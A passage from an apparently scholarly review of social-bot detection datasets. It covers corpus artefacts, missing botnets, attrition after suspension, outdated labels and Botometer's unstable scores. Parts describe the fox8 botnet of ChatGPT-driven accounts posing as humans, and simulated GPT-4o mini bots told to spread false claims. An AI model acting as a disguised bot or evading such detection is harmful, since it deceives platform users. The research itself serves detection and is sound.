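In *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to train a detector to ignore which corpus an account came from. They trained it on 13 earlier corpora and tested it on TwiBot-20 and on fox-2023, a botnet driven by a language model. They used one language model to summarise each account's posts and trained a smaller one to classify the account from its profile and this summary. During training, another component predicted which corpus each account came from, and the team penalised the detector whenever its internal representation of an account made this prediction easy.

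The detector was 96 per cent accurate on fox-2023 and 80 per cent accurate on TwiBot-20. A simple neural network trained on profile data got 54 per cent on fox-2023, with a standard deviation of 23 points over five runs. The penalty itself added only about one point on each test. In the same comparison, a detector's accuracy on TwiBot-20 fell from 70 to 68 per cent when combined with a 2025 method by Song and colleagues that adjusts detectors to new data.

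Eighty per cent is a good result on a corpus the detector was not trained on. But Hays and colleagues got 82 per cent on the same corpus, TwiBot-20, from verified status alone, although their decision tree was trained on it. The new detector may have learned the same rule, because its training data included celebrities and verified users labelled human.

Qiao and colleagues also compared the bots in four corpora. They found that the newer bots wrote more emotionally and aggressively and posted more about politics and cryptocurrency, and they described this as a shift. But the oldest bots in the comparison are cheap followers sold by three shops, and the newest belong to a single botnet that posts opinions. These two kinds of bot would probably differ in the same ways even if they had been collected in the same year.

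Other recent work relies directly on features that may be artefacts. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) recommends features such as account age and follower count because a language model cannot rewrite them. These features gave an AUC of 0.977 on 2,432 hand-labelled accounts. In that dataset, 46 per cent of the humans but 1 per cent of the bots are verified, and the humans' accounts are 2.7 years older on average. This suggests that the human class contains many prominent people. Account age was the most useful feature, although Kai-Cheng Yang and colleagues had left it out of their detector as an artefact of the collection date.

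Katyal did not test the detector on labelled accounts from another corpus, but he did run it on an unlabelled sample of 100 accounts from TwiBot-20. It scored only 16 of them above 0.5. About 56 per cent of the accounts in TwiBot-20 are labelled "bot", so if the sample is typical, the detector missed at least 40 of roughly 56 bots.

Katyal's work also shows why deleting a suspicious feature is not enough. When he removed six profile features, including verified status, the AUC fell by only 0.001. Prominent people also have many followers and old accounts, so a detector can still recognise them without their verified status.

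### The reply

Cresci and colleagues, several of whom helped build the datasets, object that Hays's team blames the datasets' creators for something inherent in bots. They argue that each botnet has one operator and one goal, so its accounts share habits that other accounts don't. A dataset of botnets will therefore look peculiar however carefully researchers collect it, and Cresci and colleagues think no complete sample of bots is possible.

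This is a good explanation of why bots from different sources are so easy to tell apart, and the Talnts promoters in the LOBO test support it. But it doesn't explain the marks of the human class, such as the word "earthquake" and the verification badge, because people don't belong to botnets. Those marks come from how researchers chose and labelled the humans. The botnet explanation doesn't make claims about change more reliable either. If every corpus contains only a few botnets, a difference between a corpus from 2013 and one from 2017 may come from a few operators.

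Cresci and colleagues also accuse Hays's team of feature leakage, which means training a detector on information used to select or label the data. They call the simple trees unrealistic and say it is unfair to compare a tree fitted to one dataset with a general-purpose detector. The warning about leakage is right for people who build detectors, because a detector that uses verified status on TwiBot-20 partly repeats Feng's labelling rule. But it is a weak objection to the study, because Hays and colleagues used the trees to find leakage and say explicitly that the trees are not meant to be useful detectors. The trees' one real limitation is that they show that an artefact is available in a corpus, but not that a more complex detector depends on it. The failures on unseen corpora are better evidence of this dependence.

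Another objection is that Hays's team criticised the whole field after testing only supervised detectors, which learn from labelled accounts. Unsupervised detectors look for groups of accounts that behave alike and don't need labels for training, and the team's experiments do not show that they fail on new bots. *BotSSCL* (2024) describes a detector that learns partly without labels and reports good results on a leave-one-botnet-out test. But the team's main claim is about the datasets, and measuring an unsupervised detector's accuracy still requires labelled accounts, which usually come from the same corpora.

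In their reply, Cresci and colleagues misread the study in places. They use it as an example of the belief that bot detection is a solved problem, but Hays's team says only that it might look that way to an outsider, and then argues against this view. Cresci and colleagues also say that Hays's team left out earlier work by Kai-Cheng Yang, Sayyadiharikandeh and Cresci, but the study cites all three.

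The two sides agree on much about the quality of the datasets. Cresci and colleagues accept that many are biased and that most new detectors train at least partly on outdated data. They also call features that reveal how accounts were collected "dangerously misleading". The two sides mainly disagree about who is to blame and whether better collection could solve the problem.

Yet they list the claim that bots become more sophisticated among the findings that have stood the test of time. As support, they mention later academic and industry studies that found similar patterns. Any of those studies that compared bots from different corpora would first have to show that the pattern did not come from how researchers collected the accounts.

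## Which bots the corpora leave out

The coverage premise is that the labelled accounts stand for the bots of their period. To test it, a researcher must first state which population they mean. "Twitter's bots in 2013" could mean all the automated accounts that existed that year or all the posts they wrote. The "Star Wars" botnet, whose accounts posted quotations from Star Wars novels, had 356,957 members, more than the 241,312 bots in the twelve main corpora combined. But its members wrote 2.4 million posts in total, less than half as many as the 433 job advertisers in cresci-2017. If a researcher pooled the two groups, an average over accounts would describe the Star Wars bots, while an average over posts would mostly describe the job advertisers.

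### No list to sample from

A random sample requires a list of the population or some other way to give every member a known chance of selection. Researchers could sample Twitter accounts this way because each account had a number, and they could pick numbers at random. For Bluesky, a newer network with open data, *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) describes how to get a list of all active accounts from one of the network's servers. But someone still has to label which of the sampled accounts are bots, and any kind of bot that the labellers can't recognise will be missing from the bot class.

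Cresci and colleagues distinguish two gaps in what researchers know about botnets. A "known unknown" is the number of accounts in a botnet that researchers have found but not fully mapped. "Unknown unknowns" are botnets that remain entirely hidden, so nobody knows their number, size or habits. Searching for more accounts like the ones already found can reduce the first gap but not the second.

A little arithmetic shows how much the second gap matters. Suppose that the known kinds of bot make up a fraction k of all bots, and that a share s of them post links. If nothing is known about the others, the true share lies anywhere between

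ks and ks + (1 − k).

Nobody knows what share of all bots belongs to the kinds that the corpora include. Suppose it is 20 per cent, and 80 per cent of the bots of those kinds have some trait. The share of all bots with that trait could then be anything from 16 to 96 per cent, depending on how many of the missing bots have it. If the figure for the included kinds rises to 90 per cent a few years later, the range becomes 18 to 98 per cent, so the share among all bots may have risen or fallen. Collecting more bots of the included kinds would not narrow either range.

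### The Star Wars botnet

Echeverria and Zhou (2017) describe in *Discovery, Retrieval, and Analysis of the 'Star Wars' Botnet in Twitter* how they found the botnet by accident while studying where people tweeted from. In early 2015 they drew a random 1 per cent of Twitter's account numbers and kept the 6 million accounts with an English-language interface. They then mapped the 20 million tweets that carried a location. Most came from places where people live, but two rectangles, one over North America and one over Europe, were thinly and evenly filled with tweets, even across seas and deserts.

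Echeverria and Zhou read tweets tagged with locations in uninhabited places and recognised passages from at least 11 Star Wars novels. The tweets came from 3,244 accounts. None had posted more than 11 times, reposted anything or mentioned another user, and all had posted from a Windows phone. Their account numbers fell in a narrow range, so they had joined Twitter at about the same time. Echeverria and Zhou then trained a simple classifier on the words in the tweets and used it to find 356,957 bots among accounts in that range with the same habits.

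The bots had joined between 20 June and 14 July 2013, and they were still on Twitter when the paper appeared in January 2017. They had escaped notice for three and a half years partly because they posted no links, followed few accounts and used sentences that a novelist had written. The operator had probably added false locations to make the accounts look more real, but the locations exposed them.

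The random sample contained 3,244 of the botnet's 356,957 accounts, or 0.9 per cent, which is about the right proportion. The bots were already in the data, but nobody had a reason to look at them until someone saw the map. The full count is probably too low, because Echeverria and Zhou searched only accounts with an English interface, and their limits on posts and followers would have excluded any bot that the operator had since put to other use.

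The Star Wars bots had all posted within a few minutes of joining Twitter and then gone silent, so Echeverria, Besel and Zhou (2017), in *Discovery of the Twitter Bursty Botnet*, looked for other accounts that had done the same. They found more than 500,000 that had joined in February and March 2012. These bots sent links, mostly for two spam campaigns, and mentioned 1.3 million different users. About 99 per cent had no followers. Echeverria, Besel and Zhou report that both botnets could fool an early version of Botometer.

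These finds complicate Cresci's history of successive waves, in which bots gained fuller profiles and more followers after about 2011. Two of the largest botnets known from 2012 and 2013 had almost no connections. The history may still be right about which kinds of bot were new in those years, but the corpora can't show that the new kinds were typical, because they contain so few of the bots that did almost nothing.

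### Retweet bots from the black market

Other bots are active but don't fit the usual criteria for recognising a bot. Retweet bots repost whatever customers pay them to promote. In *Characterizing Retweet Bots*, Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2021) studied accounts that Jennifer Golbeck had exposed by posting deliberately dull tweets from a new account and buying 100 retweets for each. About three and a half years later, 862 of the accounts that had delivered the retweets were still on Twitter. The team added 5,332 suspended accounts that had reposted the same tweets as the purchased bots.

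These bots did not fit the assumption that new accounts are more suspicious than old ones. Most of the surviving bots had joined between 2009 and 2013 but began mass reposting only in March 2017. Of the suspended accounts, 70 per cent had joined within four days in October 2013, but most of the group became active only in 2015.

The surviving bots also posted less than bots are supposed to. On its busiest day, a surviving bot typically posted 25 to 40 times, and only 16 per cent ever reached 50, so a rule of 50 posts a day would miss most of them. Among the human accounts used for comparison, 42 per cent had reached 50, but this is weak evidence about ordinary people because the team took those accounts from older corpora, which include celebrities and people who post heavily about shares.

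Unlike the Rome reposters, the bots also did not promote just one account, and they were less likely than the humans to repost something within a minute of its appearance. More than half of the suspended bots had more followers than accounts they followed.

Elmas and colleagues conclude that many of the surviving bots were hijacked accounts belonging to ordinary people. Thirty-three owners wrote on Twitter that their accounts had been hacked. This is direct evidence for only 4 per cent of the 862 accounts, although owners who had stopped using Twitter would have had no reason to complain. The sudden start and end of the reposting also fit hijacking. If these accounts were hijacked, "bot" is a correct label for them only for a few months of 2017. A researcher who downloaded their full histories would attribute years of a person's posts to a bot, and the bot would appear to change its behaviour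 abruptly when the hijacker took over.

The corpora include some of these bots. Of the 862 surviving accounts, 797 also appear in stock-2018, where 133 of them are labelled human. But only 38 of the 5,332 suspended accounts appear in that dataset.

All these bots came from the sellers that one researcher happened to use, and Elmas and colleagues warn that other sellers may run their bots differently. The accounts are enough to refute a rule that every bot is new or overactive, but not to estimate how many bots are neither.

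### Languages, purposes and platforms

Language is one of the known gaps. Varol's team collected only English-language accounts, Cresci's group worked largely on Italian ones, and pan-2019 is limited to English and Spanish. Shevtsov, Antonakaki and colleagues (2020) observe in *Discovery and classification of Twitter bots* that most research concerned English-speaking and Arabic-speaking users, and that the Arabic was often machine-translated into English first.

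Shevtsov's team came unusually close to covering a stated population. They collected 720 million tweets from Greek-speaking users, nearly everything those users posted from 2016 to 2018. They then looked for near-copies posted within ten minutes of each other. If A and B are the sets of words in two tweets, the tweets counted as near-copies when

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| ≥ 0.7,

meaning that at least 70 per cent of all the different words in the two tweets appeared in both. This led to 1,850 accounts that had copied often enough to rule out coincidence. Some of their botnets lasted only briefly, while others grew over the three years. The study is good evidence about synchronised copying among Greek speakers. It can't describe Greek-speaking bots in general, because a bot that wrote its own posts or waited an hour before copying would have escaped.

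The early corpora also have few political bots. All the bots in cresci-2015 are fake followers, and only 991 of the 10,924 bots in cresci-2017 promoted a politician. By contrast, every account in midterm-2018 discussed an election. Conversational bots are even rarer, and none of the eight groups in cresci-2017 consists of them.

The choice of event can matter as much as the choice of corpus. Ng and Carley's figure of 20 per cent bots is an average over seven subjects, including elections, the coronavirus and two superhero films. In the US election data, the share was 43 per cent. Even a sample as large as theirs, about 200 million Twitter users, doesn't solve the coverage problem, because the detector that labelled it may miss kinds of bot absent from its training data.

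Labelled data are much scarcer outside Twitter. *Karma Chameleons*, a thesis on the discussion site Reddit, describes research on detecting Reddit bots as scarce, though *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026) has since surveyed these bots. The automatically labelled corpus in *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* comes from the Chinese platform Weibo.

The *Bot Into The Fediverse Dataset* covers real public accounts on Mastodon, a network of independently run servers. The accounts were collected in January and February 2025, and each is labelled bot or non-bot. To protect privacy, the dataset's creators released calculated features and left out usernames, account numbers and the text of posts. Other researchers can train detectors on these features, but they can't look up an account to check its label or track its later activity. They also can't compare the bots with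 older ones on any feature that the creators did not calculate.

### Old accounts, new bots

Accounts are usually older than the corpus that contains them. The botnets described here show a further problem, which is that an account may have existed long before it started acting as a bot.

| Botnet | Joined Twitter | Known activity as bots |
|---|---|---|
| Bursty | February–March 2012 | First minutes after joining |
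| Star Wars | June–July 2013 | First minutes after joining |
| Retweet bots, suspended | 70% in October 2013 | Mostly April 2015 to September 2017 |
| Retweet bots, surviving | Mostly 2009–2013 | March–August 2017 |
| Fox8 | Mostly before mid-2016 | By April 2023 |

Grouping bots by the year they joined would put the surviving retweet bots in the same cohorts as Chao Yang's spammers and the Bursty bots. It would also put most of the fox8 bots, which used ChatGPT, in cohorts from years before ChatGPT existed. Grouping by period of activity would avoid this, but most corpora don't record when an account was acting as a bot.

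### After free access ended

Much of the older work relied on Twitter's API, the interface programs use to request data. Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023, and Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, warned that it might become impossible to repeat their analysis or find new bots of the same kind. The largest Twitter corpora stop at about 2022. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (May 2026) still compared its simulated bots with real corpora whose names date them to 2015, 2017, 2020 and 2022.

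Just as the data became harder to get, operators began to use large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *TRACE-Bot* that most public Twitter corpora contain older kinds of bot. They ran their own tests on fox8-23 and BotSim-24, two of the few corpora with bots driven by language models.

Yang and Menczer found the fox8 bots through the operator's carelessness. ChatGPT often introduced a refusal with words such as "as an AI language model", and some bots posted these refusals automatically. A search for the phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 returned 9,112 accounts. The researchers checked 100 of them and judged that 76 were probably people, many of whom were sharing something ChatGPT had written. Among the others they noticed repeated links to three dubious websites, so they collected every account in the search results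 that had linked to one of these sites. This gave them the 1,140 bots of fox8-23. (Wang and colleagues say that the corpus has over 9,000 accounts, but that is the number from the first search.)

The evidence that these accounts formed a botnet is strong. They followed one another at a nearly uniform rate, used stolen photographs and promoted the same websites. But the corpus leaves out many likely bots from the same search. If 24 per cent of the 9,112 accounts were bots, as a check of 100 suggested, there were about 2,200 bots, roughly 1,000 more than the corpus contains. Because the check was so small, the number left out could be anywhere from a few hundred to nearly 2,000. Yang and Menczer used the remaining accounts as a comparison group of people interested in AI, so this group probably contained bots too.

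More careful operators would have filtered out posts in which the language model refused a request, and Yang and Menczer call fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg". The bots' purposes are also uncertain. Of the 1,205 posts that revealed a language model, 81 per cent were refusals to write something harmful, but the researchers point out that ordinary requests seldom produce refusals, so this doesn't mean that most of the bots' posts were meant to be harmful.

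The human accounts in fox8-23 are also a problem, because their posts date from different years than the bots' posts. Yang and Menczer took 285 people from each of four older corpora, including gilani-2017 and varol-2017, with posts that researchers had collected years before ChatGPT. This made it very unlikely that a language model had written the humans' posts, but anything that changed on Twitter between the two periods can help to separate the humans from the bots. Wang and colleagues report 98 per cent accuracy on fox8-23, and part of that may come from differences between the years.

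Yang and Menczer tried to find similar bots among random accounts in May 2023. They scored 1,986 accounts with OpenAI's detector of machine-written text, using the cut-off that had worked best on fox8-23. It flagged 815 (41 per cent). They examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious, so the cut-off, though it worked well on one botnet, was useless for estimating how common such bots were.

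### Simulated bots

Researchers can avoid having to find bots by making their own. In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that people can no longer label bots reliably, and that it would be unethical to release large numbers of disguised bots on a real platform. They therefore collected posts and comments by 1,907 Reddit users from six news forums between June 2023 and June 2024, and ran 1,000 bots in a simulated copy of these forums. The bots used GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI. The researchers instructed them to spread false claims about three subjects, including the war in Ukraine, and to discuss other news as well.

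The bot labels in the resulting corpus, BotSim-24, are certain, but the bots' behaviour reflects the researchers' choices. For example, the team measured how often real users posted and commented, and had the language model give the bots similar figures. If the bots post about as often as people, that results from the design and isn't evidence of what operators do on Reddit.

The team concludes that methods which worked on older corpora do worse on these bots. Detectors that use only profile data did do worse, with accuracy of 71 to 78 per cent on BotSim-24 and 80 to 86 per cent on TwiBot-20. But BotRGCN, which uses connections between accounts, did better on BotSim-24 (90 per cent) than on TwiBot-20 (87 per cent) or TwiBot-22 (80 per cent). The simulation may have helped BotRGCN, because the Reddit users had written their comments before the bots existed and so could not reply to them.

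Other simulated corpora have similar limits. The OASIS simulation produces only bots, so *Beyond Individual Mimicry* added 1,000 human accounts from elsewhere, and a detector could learn to distinguish the two sources instead of bots from humans. *BotVerse* (2026) feeds real Bluesky content to simulated accounts, and *TeleTwin* (2026) imitates discussion of a crisis on the messaging service Telegram. Both are useful for testing detectors under controlled conditions, but they don't show which bots are active on Bluesky or Telegram.

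*A LLMs-driven social bots dataset collected from Chirper.ai* contains 36,762 accounts from April to June 2023, nearly all of them writing in English or Chinese. Chirper.ai is a social network for AI characters, so the accounts really are bots, and they posted publicly. But they had no reason to pass as human and mostly talked to one another. Researchers can use the dataset to study how language models behave in such a setting, but not how an operator would use them to deceive people.

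In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) say that many detectors of AI-written posts fail in real use because ground truth is lacking. They had language models impersonate real users, and paired human and machine-written messages in several languages and from several platforms. Because each pair starts from a real user, the human and machine-written messages differ less in subject and period than those in fox8-23. But the corpus contains only messages, so it can't be used to study how often a bot posts, whom it follows or how long it stays active.

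## What happens to a corpus after release

A corpus that starts with the right bots and labels can still fail the preservation premise, because its record of what the accounts did shrinks over the years. Accounts or posts are lost through suspension, deletion or closure. This loss, called attrition, affects every researcher who has to download a corpus again from Twitter.

### Why many corpora are lists of numbers

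Zubiaga (2017), in *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, quotes the clause in Twitter's developer policy that restricted people sharing Twitter data to distributing only tweet and user IDs. An exception allowed up to 50,000 full tweets or profiles per recipient per day, but not through an automated service. At that rate, giving one recipient the 8.4 million posts by human accounts in cresci-2017 would take 168 days.

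The rules also applied to stored copies. *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (Torres-Lugo, Pote and colleagues, 2022) describes a paid stream of notices listing the tweets users had deleted, so that developers could delete their own copies within 24 hours. Several public archives of deleted tweets had already closed at Twitter's request. Zubiaga knew of only one that was still open, Politwoops, which could keep only politicians' tweets.

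Researchers who receive a list of identifiers have to rehydrate it, which means requesting the accounts or posts from the platform again. For a list of tweets, the platform returns those that still exist. For a list of accounts, it returns each surviving account's current profile and its remaining recent posts, up to a cap. The text of a surviving tweet is unchanged, but the follower count, biography and picture date from the day of the download. Anyone who rehydrated varol-2017 in 2020 would have combined labels at least three years old with profiles from 2020. Hays and colleagues left out varol-2017 and astroturf, another corpus of bare identifiers, because so much time had passed.

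### How much disappears

Zubiaga collected 147 million tweets in real time about 30 events, from the 2012 Super Bowl to an earthquake in Ecuador in April 2016. In May 2016 he used the tweets' identifiers to download them again and recovered 81.4 per cent. For some of the oldest events, he recovered less than 70 per cent.

He found no statistically significant difference between the words in the surviving tweets and those in the full datasets. This is reassuring for research on what people discussed, because many tweets repeat one another and losing one seldom removes a topic. It is less helpful for research on bots, because if a bot copies other people's posts, all its tweets can vanish and the mix of words will hardly change.

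For tweets from 2012, the account's biography had changed in 75 per cent of cases and its username in 22 per cent. The accounts had gained almost 8,000 followers on average. A study that rehydrates accounts to find out how many followers bots had in 2012 will therefore get the wrong numbers, even for accounts that survived.

Later losses were heavier. Elmas (2023), in *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, tried in October 2021 to download 3.48 million random tweets from 2020 and recovered 61 per cent. Seventy per cent of tweets about the iPhone remained, but only 15 per cent of those about the QAnon conspiracy theory did, because Twitter had removed 70,000 accounts that promoted it. Age alone cannot predict how much of a corpus is left, since Zubiaga's tweets were up to four years old and survived better than Elmas's random tweets, which were all less than two years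 old.

Across the datasets for which Twitter gave reasons, 54 per cent of the missing tweets were lost to account suspensions, 34 per cent to deletion and 10 per cent to accounts going private. These shares varied by subject, and suspensions accounted for only 15 per cent of the missing tweets about the death of the basketball player Kobe Bryant.

Elmas also points out that when Twitter suspends an account, other users' reposts of its tweets disappear. A bot that only reposts can therefore lose the record of its activity even if it is never suspended. If Twitter had suspended the candidate for mayor of Rome, anyone who rehydrated the 991 accounts that promoted him would have found little evidence of that promotion.

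Missing posts have misled researchers. In earlier work on Turkey, Elmas and others found that bots had created at least 47 per cent of local trending topics. For 70 per cent of these fake trends, all the tweets that had pushed the topic onto the trending list were gone. At least five studies had attributed such a campaign to the public, because only the public's tweets were left by the time researchers collected the data.

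Elmas could measure these losses because the Internet Archive had saved a random 1 per cent of tweets as they appeared, including those that users later deleted. But this archive can't replace a lost bot corpus. The bought followers in cresci-2017 had posted an average of 58 tweets each, so a 1 per cent sample would contain, on average, less than one tweet per account.

### Accounts that delete in bulk

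Ordinary people delete many tweets. Almuhimedi, Wilson and colleagues (2013), in *Tweets are forever*, collected 1.6 million deleted tweets from 292,000 users in one week. The deleted tweets differed from the others in ways that included the apps that had sent them, which Gilani's student judges had used as a clue. Mondal, Messias and colleagues, in *Managing Longitudinal Exposure of Socially Shared Data on the Twitter Social Media*, found that more than 28 per cent of six-year-old public tweets were no longer accessible because users had deleted the tweets, closed their accounts or made their accounts private.

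Some accounts use deletion as a tool. Torres-Lugo and colleagues recorded deletions for 30 days in April and May 2021, counting only accounts that deleted at least ten tweets in a day. These 11.6 million accounts deleted almost 1.2 billion tweets. Most reached the ten-tweet threshold on only one day, but 27,065 reached it every day.

The team identified two kinds of abuse. Twitter allowed 2,400 tweets a day, and 1,715 accounts got round this limit by deleting old tweets to make room for new ones. Among the accounts that did this more than once, some posted more than 26,000 tweets in a day. The 1,715 include some innocent accounts, such as Amazon's customer service, which may have had permission to exceed the limit. Other accounts worked in groups, repeatedly liking and unliking the same tweet, probably to raise it in Twitter's rankings, before its author deleted it.

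A researcher who later rehydrates accounts that delete tweets daily will see only a fraction of their activity. A typical tweet removed by one of these accounts was about 39 days old, so most of the evidence would be gone within a few months. An account that had posted thousands of times a day could then appear quiet, and a threshold of 50 posts a day would miss it. Researchers who track an account's public post count will also underestimate the loss, because new posts offset deletions in the count. Torres-Lugo's team found that this method missed 45 per cent of deleted tweets on average.

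Accounts that deleted tweets on more days also got higher scores from a version of Botometer. This is weak evidence that bots delete more than people, because the detector is often wrong and bulk deletion may itself affect the score by lowering the account's post count. But heavy deletion does occur in follow trains, groups of mutual followers whose members some researchers have labelled as bots. According to *The Manufacture of Partisan Echo Chambers by Follow Train Abuse on Twitter* (2020), their organisers deleted at least 420 tweets a day on average, against 73 for a comparison group.

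How a team finds accounts also affects how many heavy deleters its corpus includes. *How Twitter Data Sampling Biases U.S. Voter Behavior Characterizations* (2020) found that accounts sampled through their tweets were much more likely than others to have lost at least 100 posts in about three months. A corpus such as midterm-2018, built from users of election hashtags, probably has more of these accounts than a random sample of users would.

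### Which labelled bots survive

*False Information, Bots and Malicious Campaigns* (Akhtar, Ikram and colleagues, 2023) reports that 66,348 of the 174,306 accounts in the Bot Repository, or 38 per cent, were still active in September 2022. Citing *Social Botomics* (Dimitriadis, Georgiou and Vakali, 2021), it also reports that 26 per cent of the bot profiles had survived. If the two figures cover the same accounts at about the same time, human accounts survived at a higher rate than bots.

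The share of accounts that survive varies greatly between corpora. Twitter suspended most of the bots in midterm-2018, but at first suspended only a minority of those in stock-2018. Alzahrani and colleagues collected posts up to 2021, and their data included 560 of the 3,351 bought followers.

The bots that survive can also differ from those that disappear. Akhtar's team showed this with Twitter bots that replied to anyone who mentioned Metamask, a cryptocurrency wallet. When the researchers posted the word "Metamask", the first reply came in under nine seconds. They started from one such bot, mapped its followers and the accounts those followers followed, and found two groups. The bots in the first group posted scams and had about 125 followers each within the network. Those in the second posted nothing and existed only to follow the first group.

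By 6 July 2022 Twitter had suspended three accounts in this network. By the end of August it had suspended most of the scammers and none of the silent followers. If a corpus of the whole network were rehydrated in September, most of the scammers would be missing, and the bots would appear to post seldom even though the operator hadn't changed anything.

In at least one corpus, though, the two classes shrank at almost the same rate. For *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tried to use all of varol-2017 in the spring of 2019, and could still use 699 of the 826 bots (85 per cent) and 1,462 of the 1,747 humans (84 per cent). Most of their failed requests were for accounts that had gone private rather than disappeared. The counts alone don't show whether Twitter had seen no reason to remove most of these bots, or whether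 many of the accounts labelled "bot" belonged to people, who left at the same rate as everyone else.

### How attrition can concentrate errors

If a platform removes real bots faster than people leave, people mislabelled as bots make up a growing share of the accounts that remain. Suppose a team labels 1,000 accounts as bots, but 100 of them belong to people. The platform later removes 95 per cent of the 900 real bots, which leaves 45, and 20 of the 100 people leave, so 80 remain. People now make up 64 per cent of the 125 surviving accounts, up from 10 per cent originally.

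No annotator made a new mistake. In general, if e is the share of "bot" labels that are wrong at the start, h the share of the mislabelled people who remain and b the share of real bots that remain, then

share of surviving "bots" who are people = eh / (eh + (1 − e)b).

The outcome depends on the starting error and on h/b, the ratio of the survival rate of people's accounts to that of bots. In the example, a person's account is 16 times as likely to survive as a bot. The table holds the 100 wrong labels and the 80 remaining people constant and varies only the survival rate of the real bots.

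| Share of real bots that survive | Real bots left | People left | Share of surviving "bots" who are people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 80 | 64% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 31% |
| 80% | 720 | 80 | 10% |
| 95% | 855 | 80 | 9% |

In the second row, 260 of the 1,000 labelled bots survive, or 26 per cent, which is close to the Bot Repository's figure. The starting error of 10 per cent is still an assumption, because nobody has measured it for the Repository as a whole.

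In the last row, the real bots outlast the people and the labels become slightly more accurate. This could happen with harmless automation, such as the self-declared bots in botwiki-2019. Twitter had little reason to remove a bot that posts computer-generated art, and a program doesn't lose interest in Twitter as a person might. (Its owner might, of course, and switch it off.)

The example also assumes that mislabelled people are as likely to stay on Twitter as anyone else, which is doubtful for some corpora. Annotators tend to mistake people for bots when they behave oddly, for instance by advertising all day or following thousands of strangers, and Twitter suspends people for such behaviour too. If it removed 95 per cent of the mislabelled people as well, the error rate would stay at 10 per cent. Label errors should become most concentrated where the mislabelled accounts are quiet and harmless,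 like that of the woman who had once asked Microsoft for help.

Attrition, by contrast, makes the human labels more accurate. If 50 of 1,000 accounts labelled "human" are really bots, the same rates of loss leave two or three bots among about 760 people. A rehydrated corpus can therefore have very good human labels and very bad bot labels.

This complicates any attempt to check old labels by looking at the accounts today. In the example, the original team mislabelled 10 per cent of its bots, but 64 per cent of the 125 survivors were people. A critic who took the survivors' figure as the original error rate would overestimate it. To estimate that rate, the critic would need the posts and profiles that the annotators saw, or at least to know why each missing account had gone.

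None of this affects researchers who use only the original files. The posts stored with cresci-2017 are still there, whatever happened to the accounts. But the files contain nothing posted after the team collected them, so anyone who wants to follow the same bots for longer has to rely on the accounts that are still on Twitter.

### Labels that go out of date

A label that was right when assigned can also become wrong later. An account may pass to a new owner but keep its number, so its entry in the corpus stays the same. The traders in Kolomeets's experiment on VKontakte sold accounts that had belonged to real users. If an earlier corpus had labelled one of those accounts "human", the label would have become misleading when the account was sold.

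Hijacking can make a "bot" label temporary, as it probably did for many of the retweet bots active in 2017. Other operators reuse their own accounts. Elmas describes political trolls who delete all their tweets, reset their profiles and start again in a different role. Rehydrating such an account attaches the old label to the new persona, with no sign of the mismatch.

Less dramatic changes to an account can also make its label unreliable. An owner may switch off a bot's software and post by hand, or abandon the account. A politician whose account was clearly "human" when labelled may be promoted and leave it to staff who schedule its posts, which makes the label open to dispute.

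Akhtar and colleagues criticise the usual assumption that one label lasts for an account's lifetime. There seem to be no good figures on how often labels go out of date. Zubiaga found that biographies and usernames change, but this doesn't show how often labels do, because people also edit their profiles without selling their accounts. A corpus could at least record when someone labelled each account and which posts they looked at, so that later users would know which part of the account's history the label describes.

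### One detector over three months

Labels from detectors can change much faster than the accounts do. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser requested Botometer's scores for the same 4,134 accounts every day from 3 March to 2 June 2019, and obtained 374,724 scores. Except for the accounts from varol-2017, they chose accounts that a person could classify easily. The humans they chose were 516 members of the German parliament and 502 members of the US Congress. The bots were 928 mostly English-language accounts, largely from the Botwiki catalogue, and 27 German ones.

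Botometer separated American politicians from English-language bots well, with an AUC of 0.93 (0.5 is chance). The AUC fell to 0.77 when German politicians replaced the Americans, and was 0.76 when the bots were German too. The last figure is based on only 27 bots, but the first two are based on the same set of English-language bots and large groups of politicians. Botometer was clearly worse with the German accounts, though language may not be the only reason, because politicians who rarely tweeted may also have been harder to classify.

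The team then estimated how Botometer would perform with Keller and Klinger's cut-off of 0.76 in a population where 15 per cent of accounts were bots. Across all the accounts, 41 per cent of those flagged would be people, and Botometer would miss about 80 per cent of the bots. For the German politicians and the English-language bots, 76 per cent of the flagged accounts would be people. The 41 and 76 per cent figures would be higher if bots were rarer.

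Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians might have used some automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who had scored above the cut-off and found one who had used it, to copy Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had hardly been active at the time.

The next table gives the share of accounts in each group whose score crossed a cut-off at least once during the three months. The last column uses Botometer's "complete automation probability" and a cut-off of 0.25 that another team had used.

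| Group | Crossed 0.76 on the ordinary score | Crossed 0.25 on the automation probability |
|---|---|---|
| English-language bots | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| German bots | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| Bots in varol-2017 | 13.9% | 17.7% |
| German politicians | 7.4% | 10.7% |
| Humans in varol-2017 | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| US politicians | 0.6% | 1.0% |

More than a quarter of the English-language bots would thus have been classified as bots on one day and as humans on another, although most of them openly said they were bots. This share includes every account that crossed the cut-off at least once in 92 days, so the share that changed between any two given days would be smaller. Bots may also have crossed the cut-off more often because more of them scored close to it, but their scores did vary more from day to day.

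Botometer's scores for the accounts in varol-2017 were steadier than its scores for the other bots, probably because its developers had trained it on the varol-2017 accounts. Its scores may therefore be least stable for accounts unlike its training data, which researchers most need it to label. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested the third version of Botometer. They acknowledge that the fourth performed better overall, but expected it to have similar problems with other languages and with changes over time.

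## How a corpus can show a trend when no bot has changed

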